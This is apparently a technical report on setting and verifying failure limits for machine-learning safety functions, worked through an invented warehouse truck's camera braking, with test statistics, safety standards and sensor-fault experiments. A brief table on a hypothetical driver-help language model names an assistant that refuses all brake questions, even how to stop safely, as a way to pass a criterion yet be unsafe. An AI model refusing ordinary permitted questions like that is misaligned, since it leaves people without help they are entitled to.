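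For inputs that resemble nothing in training, the company can specify a response instead of a correct answer, such as stopping the machine, abstaining, or handing over to a person. This is the only kind of statement that deals directly with situations nobody foresaw, but it depends on a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input, and the response must be safe. A truck that stops abruptly may drop its load, and there is no time to hand over to a person when emergency braking is needed. Adler and Klaes add that using a simple emergency stop in every situation often makes a machine needlessly slow or unavailable.

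Abstaining suits decisions that can wait. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest training a set of similarly accurate models and sending a case to a human when the models disagree strongly. When there are two possible answers, their conflict ratio is the share of models that give the minority answer, from 0 when all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. An employer could use it to choose which job applications a person should review. When a truck is heading for a person, there is no time for human review. If the camera system abstains while the driver is also failing to brake, the company should count the encounter as a missed demand.

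### A precedent for limits on degradation

Medical engineers already set limits between full performance and complete failure. Under IEC 60601-1, the international standard for medical electrical equipment, the performance of a clinical function is "essential performance" if its loss, or its degradation beyond limits the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. The standard separates this from basic safety, which covers direct physical hazards such as electric shock.

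The manufacturer first identifies what the device has to do for the patient. It then specifies performance limits for normal operation and for operation with a single fault, and assesses the risk if performance falls outside them. If that risk is unacceptable, the function is part of the device's essential performance, and the manufacturer must control the risk and verify that the controls work. For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein, the limit on flow error has to lie between a small error that may make no difference to the patient and a large one that could be fatal.

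This approach suits the warehouse because it bases the limit on the resulting harm rather than on how well the equipment worked when new. It also requires the limit to hold after a fault, which is when the company will need it. But an infusion pump's limit can be a flow that a technician can measure, while the truck's must be a failure rate over many encounters.

### From a safety target to a limit on a neural network

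A model's recall does not by itself show whether the whole system is safe, so engineers have to derive the recall they require from a safety target for the system. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete methods for tracing a model's requirements back to those of the whole system. Burton, Hodge and colleagues (2025), who studied a lane-centring function for cars, consider making requirements traceable one of the most significant challenges in this field.

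Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through such a derivation for an aircraft. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and a neural network decides for each image whether it contains one. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The pilots' own lookout remains the main protection. The derivation goes from the hazard down to the network:

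1. The safety assessment rates a malfunction of the alert as minor, partly because pilots also watch for signs. Aviation guidance tolerates a minor failure with a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of events that can cause a failure, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. Missed signs receive 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Halving this figure, on the assumption of two signs and four hours per flight, gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.
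3. The system collects the network's answers for 12 successive images. It confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections, in any order, so seven misses make it fail.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the number of misses *M* follows a binomial distribution. The probability of failure is

   P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

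   where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
5. This probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which corresponds to a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

A target of one failure in 5,000 thus allows the network to miss one image in ten. The limit can be this loose only because the network has 12 chances, and it also depends on the rule for combining them. Pai finds candidate limits for *p* ranging from about 0.087 when the rule requires seven detections to about 0.177 when it requires five. Requiring fewer detections allows a weaker network but would also produce more false alarms.

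The derivation omits false alarms, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. It also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing in the scene resembles the sign. A dirty lens would break the first assumption, so engineers cannot apply the figure of 0.1 to a degraded camera without repeating the analysis for that condition.

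One of the derived requirements is also awkward to apply. Pai sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for each group of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Three misses exceed this ratio. A network with an independent 10% chance of missing each image would have three or more misses in about one encounter in nine, even though it would confirm nearly every sign. An engineer who treated 0.187 as a limit for every encounter would reject a network that meets the safety target.

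### Why success on images is not success in encounters

The most important assumption is that misses on successive images are independent. The example aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. With a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 66 metres to stop. If nothing else takes time, about 19 metres remain for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. Twelve images taken in that time look nearly alike, so if glare hides the sign in the first, it probably hides it in the second.

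Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the network will repeat its errors, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. The paper defends the binomial formula on the grounds that engineers use it only to set requirements, and must then verify the system on correlated images, where the formula no longer applies. This is reasonable as long as they test whole encounters against the original target. If they check only the per-image figure, the safety argument fails, as a calculation with Pai's numbers shows. In each row below, the network misses 10% of all images.

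| How the misses are distributed | Share of encounters in which the system fails |
|---|---|
| Independently from image to image | About 1 in 20,000 |
| In one encounter in 50, the network misses every image; in the others it misses about 8%, independently | About 1 in 50 |
| In each encounter, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12 | 1 in 10 |

All three networks have a recall of 0.9, but against the target of one in 5,000, the first is four times better, the second is 100 times worse and the third is 500 times worse. The second is the most worrying in practice because its misses come from a small set of encounters, and a test on shuffled images would make them look like ordinary scattered errors.

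The warehouse company should therefore write its criterion per encounter with a person rather than per image. Its testers need to evaluate complete approaches, from when the system could first detect the person until the truck stops or makes contact. Recall per image is still useful to developers, who can measure it quickly to check whether a change has made the model worse.

### The limit for the invented truck

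A demand on the truck's braking function occurs when a person is in its path and the driver does not brake in time. The invented company estimates that its fleet of 50 trucks has 200 demands a year altogether, and that one missed demand in ten causes a serious injury. It has decided to tolerate at most 0.1 serious injuries a year from missed demands, or one in ten years on average. If *q* is the probability of failure on demand, the company needs

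200 × *q* × 0.1 ≤ 0.1, and therefore *q* ≤ 0.005.

The system may fail on at most one demand in 200. At that limit, the company should expect one missed demand a year. The limit is within the range of error rates that Adler and Klaes gave for common classification tasks, so it is not obviously unattainable. However, those rates are for single classifications, while the company's limit applies to complete encounters.

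The limit applies to the whole function. If worn brakes alone failed in 0.001 of demands, only about 0.004 would remain for the camera, the model and the control software. Braking that starts correctly but too late also counts as a failure, because the person is still hurt.

The company applies the 0.005 limit on the probability of failure to each lighting condition separately. Suppose that 10% of demands occurred in dim light, and that the system failed in 4% of those and in 0.1% of the others. The average would be 0.0049, just inside the limit, but for people working in dim aisles the system would fail eight times as often as the limit allows. The average would also depend on the shift schedule. If the company moved more work to the night and half of all demands occurred in dim light, the overall probability of failure would rise to about 0.02, even though the trucks had not changed. A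 system that meets the limit in every lighting condition also meets it on average, whatever the mix of conditions.

None of the three inputs is certain. The number of demands is hard to count, because most end without an injury and may go unreported. It can also grow if drivers begin to rely on the automatic brake and pay less attention. If it reached 400 a year, the limit would fall to 0.0025. The share of missed demands that cause serious injury depends on speed, so the company should recalculate if the speed limit changes. Somebody has to choose the tolerable rate of 0.1, since it isn't a measurement, and the people who walk among the trucks have an interest in that choice.

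### Criteria for language models

A language model can answer the same question acceptably in thousands of ways, so its operator cannot specify a single correct output. The operator can specify outcomes that must or must not occur, and situations in which the model must involve a person. Suppose the invented company also gives its drivers a language-model assistant that answers questions about truck faults.

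| Type of criterion | Example for the invented assistant | How it could pass and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | It does not explain how to keep driving with the braking system switched off | It refuses all questions about brakes, including how to stop safely |
| Required outcome | When a driver reports that the camera warning lamp is on, it says that automatic braking may not work and gives the reduced speed limit | It buries the warning in an answer too long to read |
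| Required escalation | When a driver reports a collision or brakes that do not respond, it tells the driver to stop and alerts the shift supervisor | It sends so many alerts that the supervisor ignores them |

The three types of criterion partly correct each other's weaknesses. For example, an assistant that refuses everything avoids the forbidden outcome but fails the required one. Each criterion still needs to define what counts as a demand. For the forbidden outcome, a demand is any request for the dangerous instructions, including a disguised one. Each criterion also needs a tolerable failure rate, because no finite test can show that a model will "never" do something.

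Writing these rules into the prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, may not be enough. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 requirements for the tasks of explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, using prompts that each included some requirements and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters, the share was only 22.9%. The lower figure is more relevant here because the assistant's required outcomes and escalations are all conditional.

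Requirements omitted from the prompt were also less stable. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not work well either, because performance on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as more were added. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the requirements mostly concerned content, style and format, so the percentages may differ for newer models and for safety rules. A supplier's model update may still change behaviour that an operator relied on but never specified.

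The company should therefore keep its criteria in the function record and test all of them after each update, including those that the prompt leaves out. It also needs a reliable way to judge the answers. Yang and colleagues used short programs and a second language model, whose verdicts agreed with human judgement in 95.6% of sampled cases. That agreement is high enough to compare prompts but too low to confirm a failure rate of 0.5%, because the checker's own errors would outnumber the real failures. People would have to review at least the answers to the most dangerous requests.

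### A template for a criterion

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) discusses several formats for specifying learned components of automated vehicles, including plain sentences, diagrams, formal logic and the training data, and proposes a table. A table suits a function record because an empty row is easy to notice. The table below combines the kinds of statement described above and shows the invented company's entries for its braking function.

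| Field | Entry for the invented truck |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect a person in the truck's path and brake if the driver does not |
| Demand | A person is in the path, and the driver does not brake in time |
| Success | The truck stops before it touches the person |
| Failure | Any other result, including late braking and demands on which the system abstains |
| Who counts as a person | Anyone whom an attentive colleague can recognise in the recording, including people who are crouching or partly hidden |
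| Operating conditions | Indoors, on marked routes, within the speed limit, in each lighting condition that the record lists |
| Limit | Probability of failure on demand of at most 0.005 in each lighting condition |
| Required confidence | 95% in each lighting condition |
| Origin of the limit | 200 demands a year across the fleet; one missed demand in ten causes serious injury; at most 0.1 serious injuries a year |
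| Property that must always hold | The truck can stop within the distance at which tests have shown that the system detects people |
| Response to unfamiliar input | The warning lamp comes on, and the driver slows to walking speed |
| Reasons to revise the criterion | More demands than estimated, a new speed limit, or a different tolerable injury rate |
| Approval | Name, role and date |

The row on who counts as a person relies on human judgement because nobody could define this in advance. However, a colleague who looks at a recording cannot recognise someone the camera did not capture, so testers have to note independently where people were standing, for example by placing dummies at measured positions.

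The company should approve the table before it sees any test results. Otherwise its managers may be tempted to adjust the limit to whatever the current model achieves. The company can change the limit later if the number of demands or another input changes, but it should not relax the limit because of a failed test.

A truck that brakes at every shadow could meet this criterion. The company therefore needs a second table for needless hard braking, with a limit derived from the risk of falling loads and rear-end collisions. The same version of the model, at the same settings, has to meet both criteria. If no setting satisfies both, the company has to improve the model or change the conditions in which the trucks operate, for instance by lowering their speed.

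## How much testing it takes to show that a criterion is met

The invented company's criterion allows its trucks to fail on at most one demand in 200, and it requires 95% confidence in each lighting condition. Testers can check this by staging demands. In each trial, a truck drives towards a dummy, nobody touches the brake pedal, and the testers note whether the truck stops in time. Fifty successes in a row are too few to show that the criterion is met, because a truck that fails on 1.5% of demands, three times the limit, would achieve them almost half the time.

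### The number of trials without a miss

Let *p* be the probability of failure on demand. The truck succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants a clean result to be unlikely if the truck is at the limit or worse, so it needs

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6.

After 598 trials without a miss, the company can claim a failure probability below 0.005 at 95% confidence. At five minutes per approach, the trials take about 50 hours for each lighting condition. In general, *n* trials without a miss support an upper limit on the failure probability of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

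The 95% refers to the test procedure, which a truck exactly at the limit would pass by luck about one time in 20. The probability that the tested truck meets the criterion is a different figure, which also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

A test that allows no misses often rejects good trucks. The company can allow one or two misses if it runs more trials, as the table shows. The last two columns give the chance of passing for trucks that are better than the limit requires.

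| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if *p* = 0.001 | Chance of passing if *p* = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% | 39% |

So a truck five times better than required would fail the shortest test nearly half the time. A failed test means that the company has not shown that the truck meets the limit, though the truck may still meet it.

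### Trials that resemble each other

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Testers will find it convenient to place a dummy in one spot and drive towards it ten times, but if the model misses the dummy against a certain rack, it will probably miss it on most of the ten approaches. Likewise, if it detects the dummy once, nine more successes add little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per site and *ρ* is the correlation between results at the same site. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 10 trials per site and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the company needs 2.8 times as many trials, or roughly 1,670 at 167 sites. If it stopped at 598, those trials would be equivalent to only about 214 independent ones,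 which support a limit of 0.014.

Repeating the test at the same sites soon stops helping. If results from the same site have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of approaches there gives no more information than five independent ones, so the testers should move the dummy to a new site as often as they can.

The design effect is an approximation, and it probably overstates how many trials are needed when a test has no misses. If miss rates varied between sites according to a beta distribution, a common statistical model, about 1,110 trials would be enough. The company does not know how its misses are distributed, so it has reason to plan for the larger number given by the design effect. If there are no misses, it cannot estimate the correlation from them, but it can measure how far from the dummy each truck stops and check how similar these distances are within a site.

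### Test conditions that differ from use

A test without failures also provides no evidence about how the truck responds to kinds of people that the testers never placed in front of it. Suppose that all the dummies stand upright, but 10% of real demands involve someone crouching, and the truck fails on half of those. The truck could pass the test and still have a failure probability of at least 0.05, ten times the limit.

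Pooling results from different conditions hides poor performance in some of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) found this in *CUBICS* with a detector for road scenes. In a standard set of driving images, it detected 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. The rate was about the same in clear daytime weather, but 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The overall figure looks precise because it draws on so many images, but it is a poor estimate of how well the detector works in fog at dawn or dusk.

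Herd and colleagues cite the foggy scenes as a reason to restrict use or collect more data, but the data already support the stronger conclusion that the rate in fog is lower than the overall rate. If the 22 detections are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in fog is about 8% to 45%, well below the overall rate. The true interval is probably wider, because people in the same image are not fully independent.

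Their remedy is to divide the operating conditions into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. This works only if someone records the situations correctly. When the researchers deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy ones, the estimate for fog became too favourable. The division also requires many more trials. Four yes-or-no features produce 16 situations, and a failure-free test of 598 trials in each would take 9,568 trials. The invented company can run separate tests for lighting because it lists only a few lighting conditions. For features such as posture and clothing, it can instead vary the dummies within each test, in proportions that match the people in the warehouse, and check any misses for a pattern.

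### Decisions made after seeing the results

The company has to set the number of allowed misses before the test. Suppose it plans to run 598 trials and allow no misses, sees one miss, and then runs 349 more trials, for a total of 947 with one miss. Either test would have been valid alone, but combining them gives a truck whose miss rate is exactly at the limit two ways to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, so the confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

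The same problem arises when engineers retrain a model after each failed test. If five successive versions are all exactly at the limit and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Retraining may improve the model, and engineers should be free to correct faults, but the record needs to include the failed tests so that a reader can judge the successful one.

Engineers can also invalidate a test by how they set the detection threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the model reports a person. If they lower it until the model misses nobody in the recorded trials, zero misses in those trials is guaranteed and is not evidence that the model meets the criterion. They should choose the threshold on one set of recordings and then test it on approaches they haven't used for any other decision.

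### A grader that overlooks failures

A person can easily see whether a truck touched a dummy, but software will probably grade thousands of recordings, or answers from the company's language-model assistant. If the grader catches only a share *s* of the failures, the chance of a recorded failure in each trial is *sp* instead of *p*. A clean test then limits *sp*, and the limit on *p* is higher by a factor of 1/*s*. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the limit on *p* rises from 0.0050 to about 0.0056, which no longer meets the criterion. The company would need 665 clean trials to compensate.

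The company also needs evidence that the grader catches 90% of failures. If it checked the grader on 20 known failures and the grader caught 18, the true share could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence, and the limit on *p* would then be about 0.0070. Known failures are scarce for a good system, so the company may have to stage some, for example by switching off the braking system during approaches to a soft dummy.

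A grader's false alarms matter less than the failures it misses, because a person can review every reported failure. A grader is dangerous when it has the same weakness as the system it grades. If a second vision model marks the recordings and also fails to detect people in dark clothing, it will catch few of the most important failures.

### Failure rates in functional safety standards

The limit of one in 200 is modest by the standards of safety engineering. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a band of failure probabilities per demand for functions that are rarely needed, and a band of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. The last column below shows how many independent trials without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that a function meets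 the weaker end of each per-demand band.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

The truck's limit is numerically within the SIL 2 band, but that band does not apply. The standard reserves the per-demand bands for functions needed at most once a year, and each of the 50 trucks needs this function about four times a year. A good test result would also not make the software compliant because, as Adler and Klaes explain, the standard applies its numerical targets to random hardware faults. It treats every software fault as systematic and prescribes development measures against such faults, without stating how effective those measures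 have to be.

Interpretations differ on whether the standard permits a learned model at all. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, point out that its software tables do not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, and conclude that it practically forbids AI in many critical systems. Braband and Schäbe argue that the AI entry in those tables concerns only AI that corrects faults in a control system while it runs, and that a model built in from the start is a feature of the system. The entry's wording, "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", supports their reading, but a cautious assessor could still refuse the model because the standard requires predictable behaviour.

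### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The most dangerous functions would need more trials than anyone could run. The classic case is software that must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. This kind of requirement prompted a well-known paper on the subject, according to the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the same reasoning as before, a test would have to run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

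Two papers from 1993 argue that no other statistical method closes this gap. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from the rate at which programmers find and remove errors. They concluded that these models still require too much testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini also considered models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind alone, but it cannot support a claim that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹.

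A second version of the software can cover for failures of the first, but estimating how often both fail together requires evidence about whether their failures are independent. If each version fails on one demand in 200 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in 40,000. If the second version instead fails on a tenth of the demands on which the first fails, the joint rate is one in 2,000. Showing a joint rate of one in 40,000 directly would take about 120,000 trials with no joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that a second version brings some gain, but no agreement on its size.

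Testing is still practical for the invented truck despite these arguments, because a limit of one in 200 is high enough to check. The arguments would apply to its manufacturer. If 50,000 such trucks were in use and the manufacturer tolerated the same total of 0.1 serious injuries a year, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁶, and showing that it was met would take about 600,000 approaches without a failure.

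### Using what engineers knew before the test

Engineers usually have evidence besides test results, such as simulations or years of operating a similar system. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few engineers could defend a complete distribution, and an optimistic one can produce almost any answer.

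Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers make only a partial statement, for example that they are 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.001. The method then assumes whatever is worst for their claim within that statement. All of the favourable 90% lies exactly at 0.001, and the remaining 10% lies just above the limit of 0.005, where a truck has the best chance of passing the test undeservedly. With *θ* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the rate it refers to and *L* for the limit, the probability that the truck meets the limit after *n* clean trials is at least

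*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence that *p* is at most 0.001 | Clean trials for a 95% probability that *p* is at most 0.005 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 187 |
| 70% | 523 |
| 50% | 734 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the number of trials by two thirds. At 50%, the company needs more than the 598 trials of the ordinary test, because a 95% probability that this truck meets the limit is a different claim from the ordinary test's and, here, a more demanding one.

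The conclusion then depends on how well the 90% is supported. Good results from the previous version of the model are weak support, since retrained models with equal scores can behave differently. Simulations are better evidence if someone has compared them with real approaches, but the company must not count the same results in both the prior and the test. For the extreme rates, the method reduces the testing needed, but not enough to make it practical. With 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, showing 10⁻⁹ would still take about 95,000 years of failure-free operation.

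### Independent layers and a lower claim for the model

Engineers can also change the system so that it depends less on the model. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), favours several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on one alone. The regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI and having conventional systems restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range.

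Suppose the invented company wanted a stricter limit of one failure in 20,000 demands. Testing the camera system alone would take about 60,000 clean approaches. If a simple distance sensor also triggered the brakes and failed on one demand in 100, the camera system's limit would go back to one failure in 200, and 598 clean approaches would be enough again.

This arithmetic holds only if the two layers fail independently. Both depend on the truck's brakes, and if worn brakes fail on one demand in 1,000, no combination of sensors can reduce the failure rate to one in 20,000. Both sensors may also fail to detect in time a person who steps out from behind a rack at the last moment. Separate tests of each layer cannot reveal a joint failure, so the company would have to look for such common causes and test the layers together in the situations where it expects them.

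### Whether an AI component can have a failure probability

All these calculations treat *p* as a real property of the system. The nuclear regulators' paper casts doubt on that for AI components. It states that currently "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of such a component within a system, which makes it difficult to trust one with any level of integrity. The regulators also believe that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems, because nobody can trace how an output follows from the inputs, there are extremely many internal states, and earlier tests become obsolete if a system keeps learning. The paper carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, so it doesn't bind nuclear or warehouse operators.

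Other authors treat model errors statistically. Braband and Schäbe would count them towards the limit on a system's dangerous random failures. They do not think experience in use can prove that a system meets SIL 4, the highest level, because that would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. They therefore also want assessors to analyse the model itself. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a framework for justifying quantitative safety requirements.

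Pai gives the clearest definition. Since a fixed model's answers do not vary for the same image, the only chance element is which inputs occur. The model's failure probability is the sum of the frequencies of all inputs that it gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ **1**(*x*) Pr(*x*),

where **1**(*x*) is 1 if the model's answer to input *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The definition makes the number depend on the inputs as much as on the model, so it holds only as long as the mix of inputs stays stable.

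This answers some of the regulators' objections. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ does not depend on how many internal states the system has, and testers can sample a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. Continued learning is an obstacle unless the company has frozen the model. It is still difficult to draw test inputs as they will occur in use, and to run enough trials to demonstrate very low failure rates. Both problems are more serious in a nuclear plant, where the demands that matter may never have occurred.

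Pai's own example shows how much work the statistical view leaves. The paper calculates that it would take 26,393 independent images to estimate the error rate per image of a network that looks for airport signs to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. This figure is pessimistic because it comes from a bound that holds for any distribution; the usual normal approximation would give about 6,800. Testing on either number of images would not verify the safety target of one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. Verifying that target would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a miss.

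Burton and Herd (2023) describe a significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Herd and Burton consider it problematic for safety to report a measured rate as a single figure, because this ignores factors such as the size of the test. Some recent work instead tries to state how uncertain the rate is. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use Subjective Logic, a method that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Pai objects that their work does not explain how to derive suitable target values from a system's safety objectives.

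*CUBICS* uses the same logic. With its usual settings, *r* successes and *s* failures give an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which is 0.083 for 22 observations and almost zero for the 24,650 pooled ones. An engineer can use this to see where data are scarce, but should not compare the resulting expected failure rate with a safety limit. After 400 clean trials, the invented truck's expected failure rate would be about 0.0025, half the limit, but 400 trials can only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.0075. The full distribution behind the opinion gives the right answer of 597 clean trials, one fewer than the ordinary calculation requires.

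The company can defend a failure probability for the truck if it states the conditions it applies to. An entry in the function record might read: "Software version 4.2, dim light, 1,670 staged approaches at 167 sites, no misses, failure probability below 0.005 at 95% confidence for the mix of dummies and positions in the test plan." Applying that result to the people who walk in the warehouse is a judgment, and the record should give the reasons for it separately from the calculation.

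## Experiments on degraded models, sensors and monitors

A truck that passes 598 approaches with a clean lens has met its criterion only for a clean lens. To find out how a smear affects the truck, the invented company has to smear a lens and repeat the approaches. In such an experiment, engineers run the same system in the same situations with and without a fault and measure the difference. Early experiments scored image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as those in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Some newer experiments also measure whether the vehicle still behaves safely.

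### Impaired sensors

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu Apollo, driving software that uses a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults and simulated 100 traffic scenarios for each. They attributed a violation to a fault only if Apollo drove the same scenario without a violation when the sensors were working properly. Violations included colliding, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

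| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness of the camera lens | 0.5 |
| Dust on the camera lens | 1.8 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Blurred camera image | 25 |
| Object covering part of the camera lens | 25.8 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Failed lidar lines | 51 |
| Lidar knocked out of alignment | 95 |

A mechanic might log both dust and a partly covered lens as "dirty lens", but one caused 14 times as many violations as the other. The researchers explain that mist and dust soften an image but preserve outlines, while raindrops bend light and distort shapes. The invented company should therefore record what is on the lens and how much of it.

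Apollo tolerated mild camera faults partly because the lidar still measured distances. Strong light impaired the camera and lidar at once and led to many more violations. The invented truck has no lidar, so mild camera faults could affect it more than they affected Apollo.

These counts come from a search program that adjusted each fault, for example how much of the lens was covered and where, to find settings that caused violations. Randomly chosen settings caused fewer. The broken-lens result means that a broken lens can cause a violation in about a third of the scenarios if the damage takes an unfavourable form. It does not measure how often a broken lens causes violations on the road, or how often lenses break.

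Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They reproduced 60% of the selected cases with a partly covered camera lens, 82% with a misaligned lidar and 92% with strong light. This is good evidence that the failure mechanisms are real. But 40% of the covered-lens cases did not recur, so a company should not record a simulated failure rate without physical tests.

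An experiment can test a compensatory measure together with the fault. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a device that uses air pressure to reduce the effect of rain on a vehicle's camera. In rain, the average pedestrian detection rate was 8.3% without the device and 41.6% with it. Even with the device, the model still missed more than half of the pedestrians. The rates come from a single 100-second recording for each condition, so they are weak evidence of how well the device would work with other cameras or in heavier rain.

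Faults can also combine. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings, includes a broken lens with condensation and a misaligned sensor in fog. Six single faults make 15 pairs, so the company would have to choose pairs to test that have a common cause, such as a collision that cracks the lens and shifts the camera.

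For the truck, the most useful measurement is the distance at which the system first detects a dummy, because it determines the highest speed at which the truck can stop in time. The company could smear the lens by increasing amounts, measure this distance over many approaches at each amount, and set a speed limit for each. The limit has to be based on the shortest distances, not the average, because a truck that detects people late on one approach in ten would fail far too often.

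### Inputs that differ from the training data

Even when the sensor works properly, performance can change under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those on which it was trained or tested. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a common object detector on 2,693 ordinary photographs with people in them and on six collections of unusual pictures. The detector detected 64.3% of the people in the ordinary photographs and 66.1% in pictures with rain, snow or fog, but only 24.9% in sketches and 9.5% in tattoos.

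Bad weather probably did not help the detector. The collections show different people at different sizes and distances, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by altering a fixed set of 2,212 synthetic images from aircraft approaching a runway. Its detector made an error on 20.2% of the unaltered images.

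| Alteration | Images with an error, mild version | Images with an error, strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 29.3% |
| Blur from poor focus | 24.6% | 61.6% |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 81.6% |

The alterations caused the additional errors, since nothing else in the images changed. However, artificial fog may not resemble real fog closely enough. To avoid a similar doubt when testing new work clothes, the company could repeat the same approaches with its dummies dressed in the old clothes and in the new ones.

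### Changed models

All these experiments kept the model fixed and changed its inputs. A developer can also change the model by retraining it or by compressing it to run on a smaller computer. Yang and colleagues' comparison of language-model versions, described earlier, showed that an update can break behaviour that an average score does not cover.

The invented company can compare two versions by replaying the same recorded approaches to both. Suppose it replays 1,000 approaches with these results:

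| | New version detects the person in time | New version does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects the person in time | 992 | 4 |
| Old version does not | 4 | 0 |

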